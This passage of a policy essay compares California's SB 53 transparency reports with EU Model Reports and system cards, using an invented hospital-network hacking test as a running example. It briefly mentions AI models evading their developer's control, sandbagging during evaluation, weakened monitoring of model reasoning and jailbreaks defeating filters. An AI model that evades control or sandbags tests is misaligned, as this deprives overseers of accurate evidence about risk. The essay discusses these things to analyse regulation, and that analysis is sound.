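The first concerns the model. A "frontier model" is one that its developer trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This is ten times the EU's threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 operations, falls between the two. The Commission can add models below the EU's threshold, but SB 53 gives California's officials no such power. The state's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

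The second threshold applies to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these developers have to publish anything about their risk assessments.

### What a transparency report must contain

The report is due before or at the same time as the developer deploys a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

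- its assessments of catastrophic risks from the model;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved;
- other steps it took to follow its published safety framework.

Developers may put all of this in a system card. Under California's law, a start-up with $100 million in revenue could release a model above the computing threshold without publishing any test results. If it had signed the EU code and offered the model in the EU, it would have to send the AI Office a complete Model Report, though perhaps with less detail.

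SB 53 doesn't specify how long the summaries must be or what they must include about methods. According to a California Assembly analysis (2025), the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer that used no outside evaluators can apparently write "none", because the law doesn't require outside tests.

Legislators deliberately kept the requirements light. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new bill left out SB 1047's requirements to disclose testing. The California Assembly also removed a plan for independent audits starting in 2030 in response to opposition.

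### Which risks count in California

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
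- evade the control of its developer or user.

This definition is narrower than the EU's list of compulsory risks. If the criminals in the invented hospital scenario direct the attack themselves, it doesn't meet the condition of "no meaningful human oversight", so the developer could argue that the scenario doesn't belong in its transparency report. The same scenario clearly falls under cyber offence in the EU. California also has no separate category for harmful manipulation, another of the EU's compulsory risks.

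A company may still test for all of these risks together. OpenAI uses one framework for both laws, and its definition of systemic risk includes California's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion. But a company that runs a test for the AI Office doesn't have to publish the result in California if the risk falls outside SB 53.

### Redactions, false statements and penalties

SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and justify the redaction, as far as they can without revealing that information, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The public is therefore better informed about redactions under SB 53 than under the EU code, where readers of a summary may never learn that something is missing.

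Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they acted in good faith and the statement was reasonable. Publishing only the model's 5% score on the invented hacking test, and not its 55% score without safeguards, could well be misleading in this sense if the test measured whether the model can attack networks on its own.

A large frontier developer that breaks California's rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, that is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine is 3%. Penalties for several violations could add up, but the EU's fines are still a far stronger threat. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, and it doesn't apply to smaller frontier developers.

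California holds AI companies to their commitments more strictly than the EU does. A large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework breaks California law, whereas a signatory that doesn't follow the EU code has not necessarily infringed the AI Act.

California's officials also receive some information that the AI Office does not automatically get. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law.

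### What changed in 2026

As of the end of 2026, the required contents of a transparency report appear unchanged since Newsom signed the law. Most of that year's changes concerned audits and other states.

California's new AI laws contain what the governor's office calls the first US standards for independent AI audits (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, 2026). Governor Newsom had signed several bills on audits and chatbots by mid-September (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). The year's legislative session ended with his signing deadline on 30 September (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

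Other states have followed California. New York amended its RAISE Act in March to match SB 53 more closely, according to Botero and Zweifel-Keegan's *The new frontier*. Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026 that also requires large frontier developers to have annual compliance audits by independent third parties, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). These audits could give outsiders more reason to trust a developer's published claims, though auditing whether a company followed the law is different from running new tests on its model.

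A federal law could still displace parts of SB 53, which doesn't apply where federal law preempts it.

### The three documents compared

| | EU Model Report | System card | California transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Audience** | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where necessary | The public | The public |
| **Legal force** | A commitment under a voluntary code that helps to show compliance with the AI Act | Voluntary, unless the developer also uses it to meet a legal duty | Compulsory for frontier developers; risk summaries only from large ones |
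| **Timing** | By the EU launch, or up to 15 business days later under certain conditions | The developer decides | Before or at deployment |
| **Methods** | Descriptions of conduct, tasks, scoring and elicitation | The developer decides | A summary of the assessments, with no list of details |
| **Results** | All results relevant to the risks | The developer decides | A summary |
| **Samples** | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation | The developer decides | None required |
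| **External evaluators** | Available reports, the evaluators' access and their influence on the decision | The developer decides | The extent of their involvement |
| **Justification** | Detailed, with safety margins and the conditions that would overturn it | The developer decides | None required as such |
| **Updates** | When something undermines the justification, and every six months for the most capable models, with exemptions | The developer decides | When the developer deploys a substantially modified version |
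| **Redaction** | Only where national security law requires it | The developer decides | Allowed for several reasons, with an explanation |

If a company launches a model in California and the EU on the same day and uses the delay the EU permits for the full report, anyone can read a summary of the test results on the company's website about three weeks before the AI Office is due to receive that report.

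The requirements for updating reports differ more than the table shows. An EU signatory may have to revise its report because of a new jailbreak, even if the model hasn't changed. SB 53 requires a new transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides which modifications are substantial.

### One hacking test in three documents

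A good system card can contain evidence that a regulator would want. As Martino Lena described it, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra covers how the company counted refusals and the reduced reliability of monitoring the model's reasoning, both of which also belong in a Model Report.

It is still possible for a card to look thorough and omit much of what the AI Office should get. The complete Model Report entry for the invented hacking test took up eight paragraphs. A system card might cover the same test like this:

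> We tested the model on 40 tasks in a simulated hospital network, with ten attempts per task and a full set of agent tools. A version without refusal training solved 22 tasks, compared with 13 for our previous model. The released version solved 2. An outside firm also tested the model before launch. The excerpt below shows how the model found an exposed password.

This is much better than the thin entry that reported only 5%, because it reveals how much the low risk depends on safeguards. Measured against the items of Measure 7.3, it is incomplete:

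| Item of Measure 7.3 | What the invented card contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant results | Three scores, but none from the test with a basic terminal or from the attacks on the safeguards | Partial |
| How the company ran the test | The number of attempts, but no limits on time or computing power | Partial |
| Tests and tasks | The number and setting, but not that 15 tasks involved unpublished flaws | Partial |
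| Scoring | No definition of a solved task | Absent |
| Elicitation | Tools and a version without refusal training, but nothing on fine-tuning, prompts or sandbagging | Partial |
| Comparison across model versions | Scores with and without safeguards | Present |
| Comparison with humans | No mention of the professionals, who solved 26 tasks | Absent |
| Risk estimates | Scores only, with no probability or severity of harm | Absent |
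| Random samples | One excerpt that staff selected | Absent |
| Evaluators' access and resources | An unnamed firm, with no account of its access | Absent |

Gaps in the system card don't show that the company breached the code, because everything missing might be in the confidential Model Report. A company could also publish a polished card and send the AI Office little more.

A California transparency report could be shorter still:

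> Under our framework, we assessed whether the model could carry out major cyberattacks on its own. It did not reach our threshold. One outside organisation tested the model, and we applied the safeguards our framework requires for models at this level.

For this risk, these sentences arguably cover all four required summaries. They don't include a score, and a reader would have to look up the threshold in the framework. A developer that already writes a system card will probably use it as its transparency report, so Californians would get the longer document, but only because the developer chose to write it.

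### What studies of published documents have found

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the safety measures in the code's third draft with what leading AI companies had already promised or done voluntarily. For each measure, they looked for relevant passages in public documents, such as safety frameworks and model cards, from more than a dozen companies. They found passages from at least five companies for most measures.

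This finding weakens the complaint that the drafters invented most of their requirements, since many had some precedent in the industry. But a passage the study counted as relevant may be only a vague promise, and the study did not test whether companies kept their promises. Although it came out one day after the final code, it covered the third draft, so it can't show how common the final version's more detailed reporting requirements already were.

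In their other study, which scored 12 companies' published frameworks, Stelling and colleagues also graded whether outsiders confirm that a company's testing methods are sound, rather than just giving the company information. One company scored 25%. It had a process for getting outside input, but only "as deemed appropriate", and it did not name any organisations or set sufficient criteria for their expertise.

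Published accounts of outside tests vary just as much. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that reporting on third-party audits differs between developers, and even between audits of the same developer's models. System cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms and give few details of their methods. The evaluators METR and Irregular have published more detail, as have OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. However, according to some analyses cited in the study, the quality of reporting has declined over time.

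The Future of Life Institute also found that most of the developers it studied published nothing on elicitation. Together, these studies are good evidence that developers do not reliably publish the details in Measure 7.3 when publication is voluntary. The studies don't show how good the Model Reports are, because none of the researchers could read them.

Researchers can check public documents for undisclosed changes because anyone can save a copy and compare it with the next version. *Silent Revision* (2026), for example, studies such changes in developers' safety frameworks. The code requires a changelog for every updated Model Report, but only the AI Office can check whether the changelog is complete.

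### Public scrutiny or fuller disclosure to a regulator?

SB 53 relies on the public, researchers and competitors to find problems by reading short reports, while the EU code relies on one office with a small evaluation unit to find them by reading long ones.

Many readers can catch an error that a few would miss. If each expert who reads a report independently has a 2% chance of noticing a particular flaw, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 18% with ten readers and 98% with 200. But extra readers only help if the report contains evidence of the flaw. If a broken tool spoiled the hacking test and the evidence is only in the logs, 200 people reading a three-sentence summary will not find the problem, while one official with the random samples might.

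Public reports can also help employees notice misleading results. An engineer who ran the hacking test would see that "solved 5%" was misleading if the company published it on its website. But the engineer might never see the Model Report, and so wouldn't know that the AI Office had received the same figure.

Confidentiality protects dangerous details, and it also makes it easier for companies to admit bad results. A company that publicly admits that a jailbreak defeats its filter in 30% of attempts can expect bad headlines, which a competitor can avoid by only calling its filter "robust". This gives every company a reason to publish less. A company has less to lose by being candid in a confidential report, and it risks a large fine if it hides a bad result from the AI Office and the Office later asks for it.

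Confidential reporting prevents outsiders from checking the regulator's work. If the AI Office overlooked an alarming result or decided not to pursue it, outsiders would probably learn of it only after an incident. With a public report, they could see the result and ask why the regulator had not acted.

Compliance with California's law is also hard to verify. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes SB 53's approach as trusting companies to design their safety practices while governments verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law's text supports this objection because, unlike the AI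 Act, it doesn't give officials a right to test a model or receive its detailed results. The Carnegie report accepts that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues, reasonably, that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) is more sceptical. It compared SB 53 with ten principles of AI governance, found only partial or vague alignment, and asked whether a law centred on disclosure is adequate for catastrophic risks. Both can be right, since a law can be a useful first step and still be too weak for the risks it addresses.

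The disagreement about publication now extends to independent reviews. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) cites an October 2026 Reuters headline that referred to "a fight over what gets made public" behind the industry's call for such reviews.

Companies could publish some details of their evaluations and send others only to the AI Office, because some are riskier to publish. Working attack code, jailbreak prompts and logs from biological tests should go only to the AI Office, but basic facts such as the number of tasks and the margin of error could be public. It is harder to decide whether scores should be public. Publishing a high score from a model tested without safeguards could attract thieves to that model, but it would also warn the people who have to defend against it. Some system cards already include such scores, so a general rule against publishing them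 would be hard to justify.

The AI Office could also make its own work easier to check by publishing a list of the models for which it has received a Model Report, with the date of each report and of its latest update. The list would not reveal the contents of any report, and because model launches are already public, it would disclose little else that is secret. Readers of a system card would then know whether the company had sent the AI Office a fuller account, and whether it had done so on time.
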